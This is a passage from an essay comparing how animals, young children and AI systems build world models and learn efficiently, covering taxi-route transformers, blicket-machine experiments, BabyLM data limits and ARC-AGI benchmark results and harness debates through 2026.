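
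The drivers had rehearsed many routes in training, so they may have retrieved parts of some answers. Griesbauer and colleagues also told them to ignore congestion and temporary obstructions. The studies are still good evidence that experts plan routes using an internal map, but they did not test how well drivers reroute when a street is closed.

### A network that has only read directions

A neural network can learn about a city without moving through it. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and computed routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections. They wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, then trained transformers to predict the next direction. They trained one on 2.9 million shortest routes and another on 91 million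 random walks, which wander before reaching the destination.

For pairs of places it had not seen together in training, the first network produced the true shortest route 97% of the time, and nearly all of its turns were legal.

Vafa and colleagues explain with a simplified version of the game Connect Four why legal moves are weak evidence of a world model. Two players drop disks into seven columns, and a move is legal unless the column is full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it has no information about the board. They therefore looked further than one move ahead and based their test on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about systems with a limited number of states and fixed rules. By this theorem, any two different states differ in some sequence of moves that is possible from one and impossible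 from the other. A network with a correct world model must then do two things:

- *Compression*: after two routes that end at the same intersection with the same destination, it must accept the same continuations.
- *Distinction*: after two routes that end in different states, it must accept the continuations that are possible from only one of them after that one alone.

The shortest-route network scored 0.10 out of 1 on compression and recognised 20% of the continuations that tell two states apart. The random-walk network recognised practically all of these continuations but scored only 0.50 on compression.

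The researchers also drew the street map that the random-walk network's routes implied. It contained streets that pointed north-west but ran east, and flyovers that do not exist. Occasional errors could not explain this, because a map drawn from correct routes with errors added at the same rate looked much more like Manhattan.

They then forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with another legal one. The streets stayed open, so a driver with a good map would only have needed to replan from the new position. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the share of the shortest-route network's routes that were valid fell from 99% to between 66% and 69%, depending on how the researchers picked the detours. With a 10% chance, it fell below 10%. The random-walk network did far better. Even with a 75% chance of a random detour at each turn, 74% of its routes were valid.

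### A good map, badly used

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the inside of the random-walk network and reached a different conclusion in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They point out that strange routes can come from a bad map or from poor use of a good one. They found internal patterns that correspond to individual intersections, and for 99.6% of the intersections they tested, they could use these patterns to tell where the taxi was with at least 90% accuracy. For 89% of the streets they checked, they could also work out the correct next intersection from the network's state at the current intersection and the next move.

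Beckmann and colleagues tested whether the network uses this map by changing its recorded position. When the taxi was one move from its destination, they replaced the pattern for its current intersection with the pattern for another intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network chose the move that would have been right from the false position. It never chose that move without the change. A separate internal signal points towards the destination, like a compass. When they removed this signal, the network still made legal turns but often failed to reach distant places.

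Most of the network's illegal turns came from errors about the taxi's position. Its patterns for thousands of intersections overlap, and on very long trips the signal for the current intersection can become weaker than the signal for another. The network then tends to make a turn that is legal at that other intersection but impossible where the taxi is. When the researchers kept strengthening the correct signal, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The network's map was therefore better than its routes had suggested, but success on the hardest detour test still only rose from 63% to 72%.

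The shortest-route network, however, gave excellent directions without anything close to a complete map. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably decode only 13% of the intersections from it. More data of the same kind would probably not have helped much, because a third network, which learned from 31 million nearly shortest routes, did no better. The random walks added variety by going down streets that no sensible driver would take on that trip, much as Tolman's unfed rats explored alleys that led to no food. The network's design also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that networks with more layers did substantially better on this task, while making networks wider barely helped.

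*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the cognitive map as a world model that animals acquire by acting, and contrasts this with AI's largely passive training on data that somebody else selected. The random-walk network is an extreme case of passive training, and it still acquired a map, but it needed 91 million trips. The rats in the sunburst maze had only five training runs. Acting may make learning more efficient, even if it isn't the only way to acquire a map.

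### From street maps to language

Networks trained on board games show the same dependence on training data. Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT on written move lists from the board game Othello, without giving it a picture of the board. A small program could still read the current position from the network's internal values. Vafa and colleagues later applied their tests to two versions of the network. The version trained on championship games usually treated openings differently even when they led to the same position, and it broke down at once when the researchers forced unexpected moves on it. The version trained on artificially generated games passed both tests almost perfectly.

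Full-sized language models are much harder to examine, because there is no complete list of the states their world can be in. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a direct shortcut to "Austin", which the model could have learned from similar sentences, but they also found an intermediate step at which a pattern for Texas becomes active. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model was combining two stored facts, which is more than looking up one answer but less than a search.

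The same researchers found something closer to planning when the model wrote rhymes. Before it began the second line of a couplet, patterns for possible last words such as "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and changing them altered how the line ended. They saw this in about half the poems they examined. Their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so these cases show what the model can do but not how often it does it.

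Animals and AI both have mixed results when tested on whether they can adapt to a change. Rats find new routes across an open arena but seldom take the shortcut in a sunburst maze, and people often repeat whatever was last rewarded even when they could plan. Some networks keep a usable map when researchers force them off course, while others give perfect directions only until the first wrong turn. The claim that animals have world models and AI has only patterns is therefore too simple, and step 2 of the argument against AI fails for at least some networks.

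A machine also doesn't have to learn its map from examples. The detour experiment used the true street map as a comparison, and this map by definition gave valid routes however often the researchers forced a turn. A navigation program that searches such a map can plan shorter routes than any driver, as long as people have surveyed the streets and someone reports closures. A harder test is a place that nobody has mapped, or a game whose rules the player must work out while playing.

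## Young children: learning by experiment from little data

Young children spend much of their day working out rules that nobody has explained to them. A five-year-old has heard far fewer words than a language model processes in training, but can learn a new board game in an afternoon. Many people see this as the clearest sign that human learning differs from anything AI does. Psychologists study how children do it by giving them small machines with hidden rules.

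### The blicket machine

Around 2000, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues showed children aged two to four a box that lit up when certain blocks stood on it. They told the children that "blickets make the machine go" and asked which blocks were blickets. *Do Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella) Diagnose Causal Relations* describes two of the sequences that children saw:

- *One cause*: block A sets off the machine alone, and block B alone does nothing. Then A and B together set it off twice.
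- *Two causes*: A sets off the machine alone three times. B alone fails once and then works twice.

Children said that only A was a blicket after the first sequence, and that both blocks were after the second. Yet in each sequence the machine lit up all three times that A was on it and two of the three times that B was. A child who only counted how often each block and the light went together would have given the same answer both times. A subtler habit learner could still tell the sequences apart if it linked B to the light less strongly once it had linked A to it, so the result rules out only the crudest kind of pattern matching.

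In *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults* (2014), Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues tested whether children can learn something more abstract, the kind of rule a machine follows. The machine needs any one blicket under an "or" rule and two at once under an "and" rule. The participants were 32 four-year-olds and a larger group of undergraduates.

1. In the training phase, one group saw blocks A, B and C fail alone and the pair A and C succeed, which fits an "and" rule. The other group saw evidence for an "or" rule.
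2. Everybody then saw the same events with new blocks. D failed alone, E failed alone, and D and F together set off the machine.
3. The experimenter asked which of the new blocks were blickets.

Someone who expects an "or" rule will call only F a blicket, because D has already failed, while someone who has learned the "and" rule will also call D one. After the "and" training, children called D a blicket in 66% of their answers and adults in 24%. In *Changes in cognitive flexibility and hypothesis search across human life history*, Gopnik, O'Grady and colleagues (2017) later added the ages in between. They found that 92% of four-year-olds called D a blicket, against 56% of six- and seven-year-olds, 28% of young teenagers and 25% of adults. *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* reports the same pattern among low-income families in Peru.

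Lucas and colleagues explain the difference with Bayes' rule. The odds on a hypothesis after new evidence are the earlier odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is under that hypothesis than under its rival. Suppose the training events are 20 times more likely under an "and" rule than under an "or" rule. A child who had given "and" rules one chance in four (odds of 1 to 3) now has odds of 20 to 3, or 87%. An adult who had given them one chance in a hundred has odds of 20 to 99, or 17%, and still favors an "or" rule. Adults' long experience of things with a single sufficient cause helps them in ordinary situations but misleads them here.

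But experience can't be the whole explanation. Gopnik and colleagues also asked people to explain why dolls had played on a risky toy or refused to. Adults tend to attribute such behavior to personality even when the evidence favors the situation. 12- to 14-year-olds overcame this tendency better than both adults and six-year-olds, even though the six-year-olds had less experience to overcome.

The blocks were new and their appearance provided no clues, so children could not have answered by retrieval or by comparing the blocks with familiar ones. The children had built a small world model of the machine from about a dozen events.

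### Toys that misbehave

In these experiments, the adult chose what the child saw, but outside the laboratory children choose for themselves, and they seem drawn to what they cannot yet explain. Schulz and Bonawitz (2007) gave preschoolers a box with two levers and two pop-up figures. Some children saw each lever work separately. Others saw both levers go down together and both figures come up, so they could not tell which lever did what. When offered this box and a new one, the first group mostly chose the new box, while the second kept playing with the old one.

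Stahl and Feigenson (2015) found something similar in 11-month-olds. Babies who had seen a toy apparently pass through a solid wall tended to bang it on the table, and babies who had seen one apparently float in the air tended to drop it. Longer play alone could be fascination, but choosing an action that fits the surprise looks much more like testing whether the toy is solid or has weight.

Adults also learn better when they can run their own tests. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) put four objects and a simulated blicket machine on a screen. Any set of the objects could be active, under either rule, which makes 32 possible explanations. When the hidden rule was "and", 69% of adults who chose their own tests picked out the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched a recording of someone else's tests. Another group planned tests but then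 saw the results of another person's, and 12% of them succeeded. Some of that last drop may be due to confusion, since the results didn't match the tests these people had planned.

### Language models at the same machine

Early language models did badly on blicket problems. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) reviews tests in which GPT-3 could not work out the causes from a list of observations. It also cites a 2025 study in which newer models reliably found "or" rules but failed on "and" rules, much as adults do.

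Samiei and colleagues then gave six models the same task as their adults. With an "and" rule, OpenAI's GPT-5 found both the rule and the right objects in 22 of 24 attempts, compared with 34 of 51 adults. In successful attempts, GPT-5 averaged 10.4 tests and the adults 11.2. The other five models succeeded in between 1 and 15 of 24 attempts. Samiei and colleagues stress that the best people still searched more efficiently than any model. But they selected those people for getting everything right, and any average would be hard-pressed to match a group chosen that way.

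So a model that had learned from a huge amount of text worked out a hidden rule in about ten tries. But psychologists have written about blickets for 25 years, and calling them "nexioms", as this experiment did, does not disguise the puzzle. The final question also spelled out the two possible rules, so no one had to think of a new kind of rule.

Alderete and colleagues made the task harder by changing the rule halfway through without warning. They improved a Claude model's results by adding a separate monitor that checked whether a rule had stopped working and, if so, prompted the model to look for a new one. The monitor resembles the coordinator that Chang recommends. By adding it, the researchers, not the model, supplied the idea that rules might change.

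### A teapot for drawing circles

Gopnik regards language models as a cultural technology, like writing or libraries, that passes on what people have already found out. With Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy, she looked for a task where passing on existing knowledge would not be enough. In one example, participants had to draw a circle without a compass, and could choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove. People associate rulers with compasses, but a ruler is useless here, while the teapot works because it has a round bottom.

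In this 2023 study, children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85.2% of the time and adults 95.7%. GPT-4 chose it 75.9% of the time and GPT-3.5-turbo 58.9%. When asked only which object went best with the compass, GPT-4 scored about as well as people. Yiu and her colleagues concluded that learning from text may not be enough for inventing tools.

In *Reasoning about Affordances*, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) object that GPT-4 was closer to the children than the children were to the adults, yet nobody concluded that children cannot invent tools. They tested 100 British adults and GPT-4o on 20 new problems with four options each, such as hammering a nail with a saucepan when a screwdriver is also available. GPT-4o scored 12 to 14 percentage points below the adults when it had to name an object at once. When prompted to assess each object before choosing, it scored 85%, less than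 one point below them. Comparing the options in words removed nearly all of the difference, and it had a similar effect in the riddle about the coffee bean.

Those models are now old, and the remaining weakness appears to be in vision. *Reasoning about Affordances* found that replacing the objects' names with pictures had little effect on the scores of people or GPT-4o but lowered the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) introduces a harder image-based test in which a model might have to notice that the jagged edge of a key can cut parcel tape. It warns that success with text does not necessarily carry over to images.

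*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison with children, supports the same conclusion. It compared models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany on six tasks. The models did well on vocabulary, sentences and mathematics. But every model, including GPT 5.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, scored close to chance on mental rotation, where the child has to decide which of two shapes is a rotated copy of a third rather than its mirror image. However, the researchers had shrunk the images and capped the length of the models' answers, and companies have since released stronger models. Tan and colleagues also note that specialised vision networks can do mental rotation well, so the failure does not extend to neural networks in general.

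### How much language a child hears

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated that the people around a child produce between about 100,000 words a month, in homes with little talk, and about a million. Developers count training text in tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) gives the size of the training text for Meta's Llama 3, a newer model.

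| Learner | Words or tokens |
|---|---|
| Five-year-old, lower estimate | 6 million |
| Five-year-old, upper estimate | 60 million |
| Well-read 20-year-old, upper estimate | 400 million |
| GPT-3 | 500 billion |
| Llama 3 | 15 trillion |

*Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, calculates that a person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. Such comparisons somewhat overstate how inefficiently the model learns, because it also picks up chemistry, case law, programming and dozens of languages. A fairer test is to train a network on only as much data as a child receives and see what it learns.

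That is the purpose of BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets the limits for the current round at 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another, and adds Dutch and Chinese to English. Entrants may go through the text ten times and use as much computing power as they like, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026).

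*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports results on this year's tasks from September. Its best network learned how to divide words into parts while it learned the language, where most models receive text that a fixed procedure has already cut up. With 100 million words, it scored as follows:

| Test | Guessing | GPT-2 design | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring the grammatical sentence of a pair | 50.0 | 74.7 | 78.2 |
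| Basic knowledge of the world | 50.0 | 54.4 | 55.4 |
| Keeping track of things as they change | 20.0 | 16.9 | 22.3 |
| Average of six tests | 42.9 | 50.6 | 53.7 |

A model trained on as much text as a child encounters thus learns a good deal of grammar but almost nothing about the world that the sentences describe. Edman and Fraser (2025), in *Mask and You Shall Receive*, note that attempts to imitate the order in which children meet language, by training on easy material first, have had minimal success. Their entry, which won the 10-million-word track for language tasks in 2025, gained more from adjusting which words the network had to guess.

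### What else a child has to go on

The table compares only the number of words that children and AI models receive, and children get more than words. Frank lists three things that might make up for children receiving fewer words: a head start from evolution, information from the senses, and conversation with people who respond.

The senses help children learn their first words. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on recordings from a camera that a boy called Sam sometimes wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of recordings contained over 600,000 video frames and 37,500 utterances, according to Popular Science's *How a baby with a headcam taught AI to learn words*. One network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and the other did the same for the words spoken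 at that moment. Training brought the two lists closer together when the frame and the words belonged together.

Vong and colleagues found that the network learned many of the words for things in Sam's daily life and could apply them to pictures it had never seen. Brenden Lake, who led the work, told Scientific American that today's models don't need as much input as they get. He has good evidence for this when the task is naming visible objects. But the network received written transcripts, so it never had to pick out words from a stream of sound, and matching "ball" to balls is much simpler than holding a conversation.

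Sight does not explain the rest of the gap either. *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* (2023) found that pictures help models learn words faster when text is scarce, but that models trained on text alone catch up with or overtake them when text is plentiful. Children born blind also learn grammar on the same timetable as sighted children, although *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) mentions that they know fewer words for things nobody can touch, such as the moon.

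Evolution cannot have supplied any words of English, but it might have supplied expectations about objects and people, or a brain that learns from them quickly. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of this a network needs. The researchers gave a network one frame of children's head-camera video and a tenth of another frame from a fraction of a second away, and trained it to predict the rest of the second frame. They did not teach it what an object was. To find an object's edges afterwards, they shifted one small patch of the picture and checked which other patches the network predicted would move too.

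After training on 868 hours of video, about three months of waking life, the network could judge which of two points was further away more than 90% of the time. It scored close to 100% on most tests of what happens when a hand pushes or lifts something. A version trained on only 132 hours from one child did about as well. V-JEPA2, a video model with a different training task, learned much less physics from the same children's videos. How a system learns therefore matters as much as what it sees. The network's success weakens the case that infants must be born knowing what objects are, though it cannot show how infants learn. The tests also did not cover whether a hidden object continues to exist.

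The value of conversation is harder to measure. A caregiver answers, corrects and talks about whatever the child is looking at, and pre-training on text includes none of this. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes a BabyLM track in which a small model learns by interacting with a larger one, but a larger model is a poor substitute for a parent who can see what the child is pointing at.

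The evolutionary reply also works in AI's favour. If a newborn starts with what evolution has built up, a network with random weights is the wrong comparison. A child at the blicket machine is more like a trained model given a new problem, and GPT-5 needed about as many tests on that task as an adult.

### Wasteful training and what it limits

If children do learn far more from each word than any language model, then step 2 of the general argument, with learning efficiency as X, is true of pre-training. That is not enough to establish step 3, the claim that a system cannot outthink people without learning efficiently.

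Engineers can train a model once and copy its weights, whereas each child has to learn from the beginning. Divided among a million copies running at the same time, Llama 3's training data comes to 15 million tokens per copy, a quarter of what a five-year-old in a talkative family has heard. Even without dividing the data this way, the amount of training needed to reach an ability is a poor guide to how high that ability is. World champions learned from AlphaZero, although its training was also inefficient.

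The argument from copying holds only if there is enough data for a model to learn inefficiently. Frank warns that developers may run out of good text. Little data has ever existed for a newly discovered disease or a language with a few hundred speakers, and a million copies of a model have no more records to learn from than one. When each trial harms a patient or takes a year of work, a learner that needs ten trials has an advantage over one that needs ten thousand. Stored patterns can also mislead a learner in a new situation, as they did the adults who kept expecting an "or" rule.

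*Language and Experience* (2025) measured this disadvantage with ten unfamiliar video games. A standard reinforcement-learning network did not finish a single level within ten lives. Agents that relied on a language model alone never finished more than one level of any game, and in seven of the ten they often finished none. People did far better, as did a program that wrote explicit theories of how each game worked and chose its moves partly for what they would reveal. In a game that rewarded systematic testing, only a quarter of the people were as efficient as this program.

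Language models have improved a great deal since then, but the comparison shows what is in dispute. People are good at learning quickly from a few well-chosen trials, and such situations require something like that ability. It doesn't seem to depend on a human childhood, since a program with the right method can do it too. It is still uncertain whether general-purpose models can do it when their training never covered rules of that kind. François Chollet, an AI researcher, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and by his definition a million copies of a slow learner are no more intelligent than one.

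## Unfamiliar puzzles and games: the ARC-AGI tests

In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet based his definition of intelligence on the distinction between skill and the ability to learn. If two students get the same exam mark, one after five lessons and the other after five hundred, the mark measures their skill, but the number of lessons is better evidence of how well they learn. Chollet argued that excellent play at a game such as Go is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce that skill with enough practice data or built-in knowledge.

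With the paper, Chollet published a collection of puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1, designed so that neither retrieval nor similarity to stored cases would help. Comparing learning speed is only fair if the learners start with similar knowledge, so the puzzles rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, a small set of expectations that people have from early childhood. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, lists these expectations: objects persist and can collide, shapes have symmetries and an inside and an outside, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. The designers leave out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

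### A puzzle worked through

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids with cells in up to ten colours. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. Here is a simple invented example:

1. A green square outline lies in the middle of a black grid. In the second grid, the four cells inside it are yellow.
2. A green square outline lies in one corner, next to a green U. Only the inside of the square turns yellow.
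3. A closed green outline has the shape of an L. Its inside turns yellow.

The rule "paint the middle of the grid yellow" fits the first pair but not the second, and "fill in squares" fits the first two but not the third. The rule "fill in whatever a green line encloses" fits all of them. If the new grid contains a closed triangle and one with a gap in one side, the solver fills only the closed one.

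The solver found the rule through a small search, proposing rules and discarding those that failed. Retrieval would not have worked, since every ARC puzzle has its own rule and ARC Prize keeps the puzzles it uses for official scores secret. The language model GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

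ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. Its puzzles take people about five minutes on average, compared with 30 seconds for the first set. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that people with no training could solve all of them, while the best program in the 2025 competition scored 24%. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored above 90% on both sets, according to Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

Such scores don't prove that a model works out each puzzle from scratch. A company can have a model write and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically, and train on the reasoning that succeeded. A secret test puzzle will then resemble one the model has trained on. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, by accident or on purpose. Google's Gemini 3 referred to colours by ARC's number code (3 for green, 6 for magenta) without being told the code. This is good evidence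 that ARC puzzles were in the training data, but it doesn't show how much they helped.

Plain search can also solve some of these puzzles. Case and Danger describe a program that does this in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. The program has no neural network and looks for short rules that reproduce the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for far less than a cent each. Combined with the neural network that had won the 2025 competition, it scored 31.53%, better than either alone. Explicit search and learned patterns seem to complement each other here, much as they do in chess.

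### Games without instructions

In March 2026 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, which object the player controls or what counts as winning. AI models receive a short message saying that they are playing a game and that their goal is to win. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The first level is easy enough that a player can sometimes finish it by luck, and later levels combine everything that came up earlier.

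The player therefore has to explore, build a model of how the game works, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. The collection has 25 public games and 110 secret ones. The secret games are harder and mostly work differently, so practising on the public ones should help little.

ARC Prize set the human baseline by paying members of the public to play at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule, so it does not mean that a typical person can solve all of them. The median successful attempt took about eight minutes.

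Scores depend on how many actions a player takes, and thinking time doesn't count. For each level, ARC Prize sets the baseline *h* to the median number of actions among people who completed it. An agent that completes the level in *a* actions scores (*h*/*a*)², up to a cap slightly above 1. If the baseline is 20 actions and the agent takes 40, it scores (20/40)² = 0.25, or 25%.

Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. An agent that completes the first three levels with twice the human number of actions and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 × 0.25 = 10%. ARC Prize also stops an agent once it has used five times the human baseline number of actions on a level.

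A low score can therefore come from failing to finish levels or from finishing them inefficiently. People lose points in both ways too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so a score of 100% is well above the human average.

### What went wrong in the spring

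When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the frontier models with a score of 0.5%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%, and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.1%. ARC Prize then studied 160 runs by two slightly newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, including the reasoning they wrote between moves.

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that, most often, a model noticed what an action did but could not fit its observations together. In one game, the player has to copy a picture in the corner by turning a bucket of paint the right way and then dipping it. Opus 4.7 had worked out by its fourth move that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never connected the two findings.

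The models also wrongly matched new games to old ones. One game looked loosely like Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, so GPT-5.5 played it as Breakout and wasted its moves. Other runs went wrong because of supposed similarities to Tetris, Pong or Frogger.

Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, attributes models' difficulty with these games to perception. A model that receives the screen as text gets 4,096 numbers and has to work out which cells are next to each other. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game in several forms. With the numbers, it made more than 200 moves without finishing. With a picture, it finished in 12 to 24 moves, and when it could also write small programs it needed six, compared with about ten for a person. This was a single run on one easy level.

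In its technical report, ARC Prize had already rejected the explanation that the format of the screen held the model back, because Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game when researchers at Duke University put better software around it. But the Duke software let the model examine earlier screens with program code, which may have helped it make out what was on them, so the two explanations are hard to separate on this evidence.

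### From below 1% to 100%

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's new model on the same set of secret games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The model used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels.

The difference between the two scores came from the harness, the software that sends the game to the model and passes its moves back. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The other harness, a "provider adapter", also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses it when it gets too long.

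ARC Prize announced its latest results on 4 December. GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, while Claude Fable 5.2 had the best result with the standard harness. The official scores on the secret games developed as follows:

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
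| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The December announcement also covered ARC Prize's own competition, in which teams write programs that must run without an internet connection. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25%, and three other teams passed 85%, which nobody had reached in the two previous years. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. The winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, confirms the ARC-AGI-2 results and puts Chen 1.40 points behind on ARC-AGI-3. According to Banwait, an early leader in the ARC-AGI-3 track had scored 1.21%. The largest companies' models are therefore no longer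 the only systems with the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 measures, although these teams built their programs for the test.

### How GPT-6 Astra played

ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the situation and planning moves. For the paint game, the rules would be that one key turns the bucket, another pours, and the level ends when the picture matches the one in the corner. GPT-6 Astra had thus built a world model and searched it. A player with such rules can test a plan without pressing any keys, which is the way to a high score because only actions count toward it.

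Such rules only help if the player remembers them on the next move. OpenAI found that the official harness had discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest part instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

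OpenAI lets users choose how much GPT-6 Astra reasons, and the results at different settings support the same conclusion. With the standard harness, the score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With the provider adapter, it was already 98.4% at medium effort. More thinking on each move partly made up for the lost reasoning. At medium effort, the standard harness also cost about two and a half times as much to run, because the model needed more actions. The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% was therefore mostly due to memory, with very little due to the ability to work out games.

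### Is the higher score fair?

ARC Prize had good reasons for using a plain harness. In its technical report, it compares a proper test to a person walking into its test centre with no idea of what is coming. A harness may contain strategies that its designers worked out, and the score then partly measures their intelligence. As an extreme case, ARC Prize showed that a program could score 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions. The Duke software was far more general, but even it left Opus 4.6 at 0% in one game while raising its score to 97.1% in another. Testing every model under the same conditions also makes it easier to compare companies.

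OpenAI replied that a test always measures a model together with its software. The company trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and keeps that reasoning in its products, ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex. The official harness discarded that reasoning, so it tested the model under conditions OpenAI had not trained it for. The two settings OpenAI changed contain no information about the games, and any paying customer can use them.

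Chollet largely agreed. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as ruling out harnesses made for the test but accepting general settings open to everyone. He thought comparing companies that use different settings could be a problem, but was acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost. OpenAI's own comparison, at least as The Decoder presented it, could not show which model was better, because it set GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% on the public games against Opus 5's 30.2% on the harder secret ones.

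The score with the provider adapter is fairer for comparing models with people. Human testers could remember their earlier thinking and did not have to start each move from a few notes. The adapter lets the model keep its own ideas but supplies none, unlike the monitor that Alderete and colleagues added to their model. The standard score is more useful for measuring how well a model can leave itself useful notes when its memory is cut off, which matters in long tasks.

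Neither harness addresses the older worry about training data. A company could train a model on thousands of generated games in the style of ARC-AGI-3, just as it could with the grid puzzles. The secret games are meant to differ enough that this wouldn't work, but a score alone can't confirm that they do. Memorised solutions would not explain the results, though, because the model had to discover the rules of games that ARC Prize had never published.

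### Learning efficiency, with a price

In April, ARC Prize wrote that AI models reason well only where they know enough about a subject and a program can check their answers, and that human reasoning has no such limit. Within five months, GPT-6 Astra had learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most of the people who finished the same levels. So step 2 of the general argument, with learning efficiency as X, is false for small turn-based games. ARC Prize also overstated how general human reasoning is, as adults' mistakes with the blicket machine show.

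The score measures only what happens during a game. It leaves out the enormous amount of text and practice used to train the model, as well as an adult tester's decades of life experience. It also leaves out money. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize's testers received about $15 a game for taking part, plus $5 for each one they solved. If efficiency included computing costs, people would still be more efficient, although the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen quickly in the past.

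How much the price matters depends on the task. Few people would pay $340 to have a model finish a puzzle game, but the same sum would be trivial if it prevented failed drug trials. But ARC-AGI-3 games are far simpler than a disease, and all the information a player needs is on the screen or a few key presses away.

### Games in the shops

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues propose a harder standard, in which an AI system must play and win the 100 most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store, with no training on any of them and in about the time a person would need. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes their prediction of "almost certain failure" for a language model playing a game it has never seen. They wrote this before the September results, which contradict the prediction for games like those in ARC-AGI-3.

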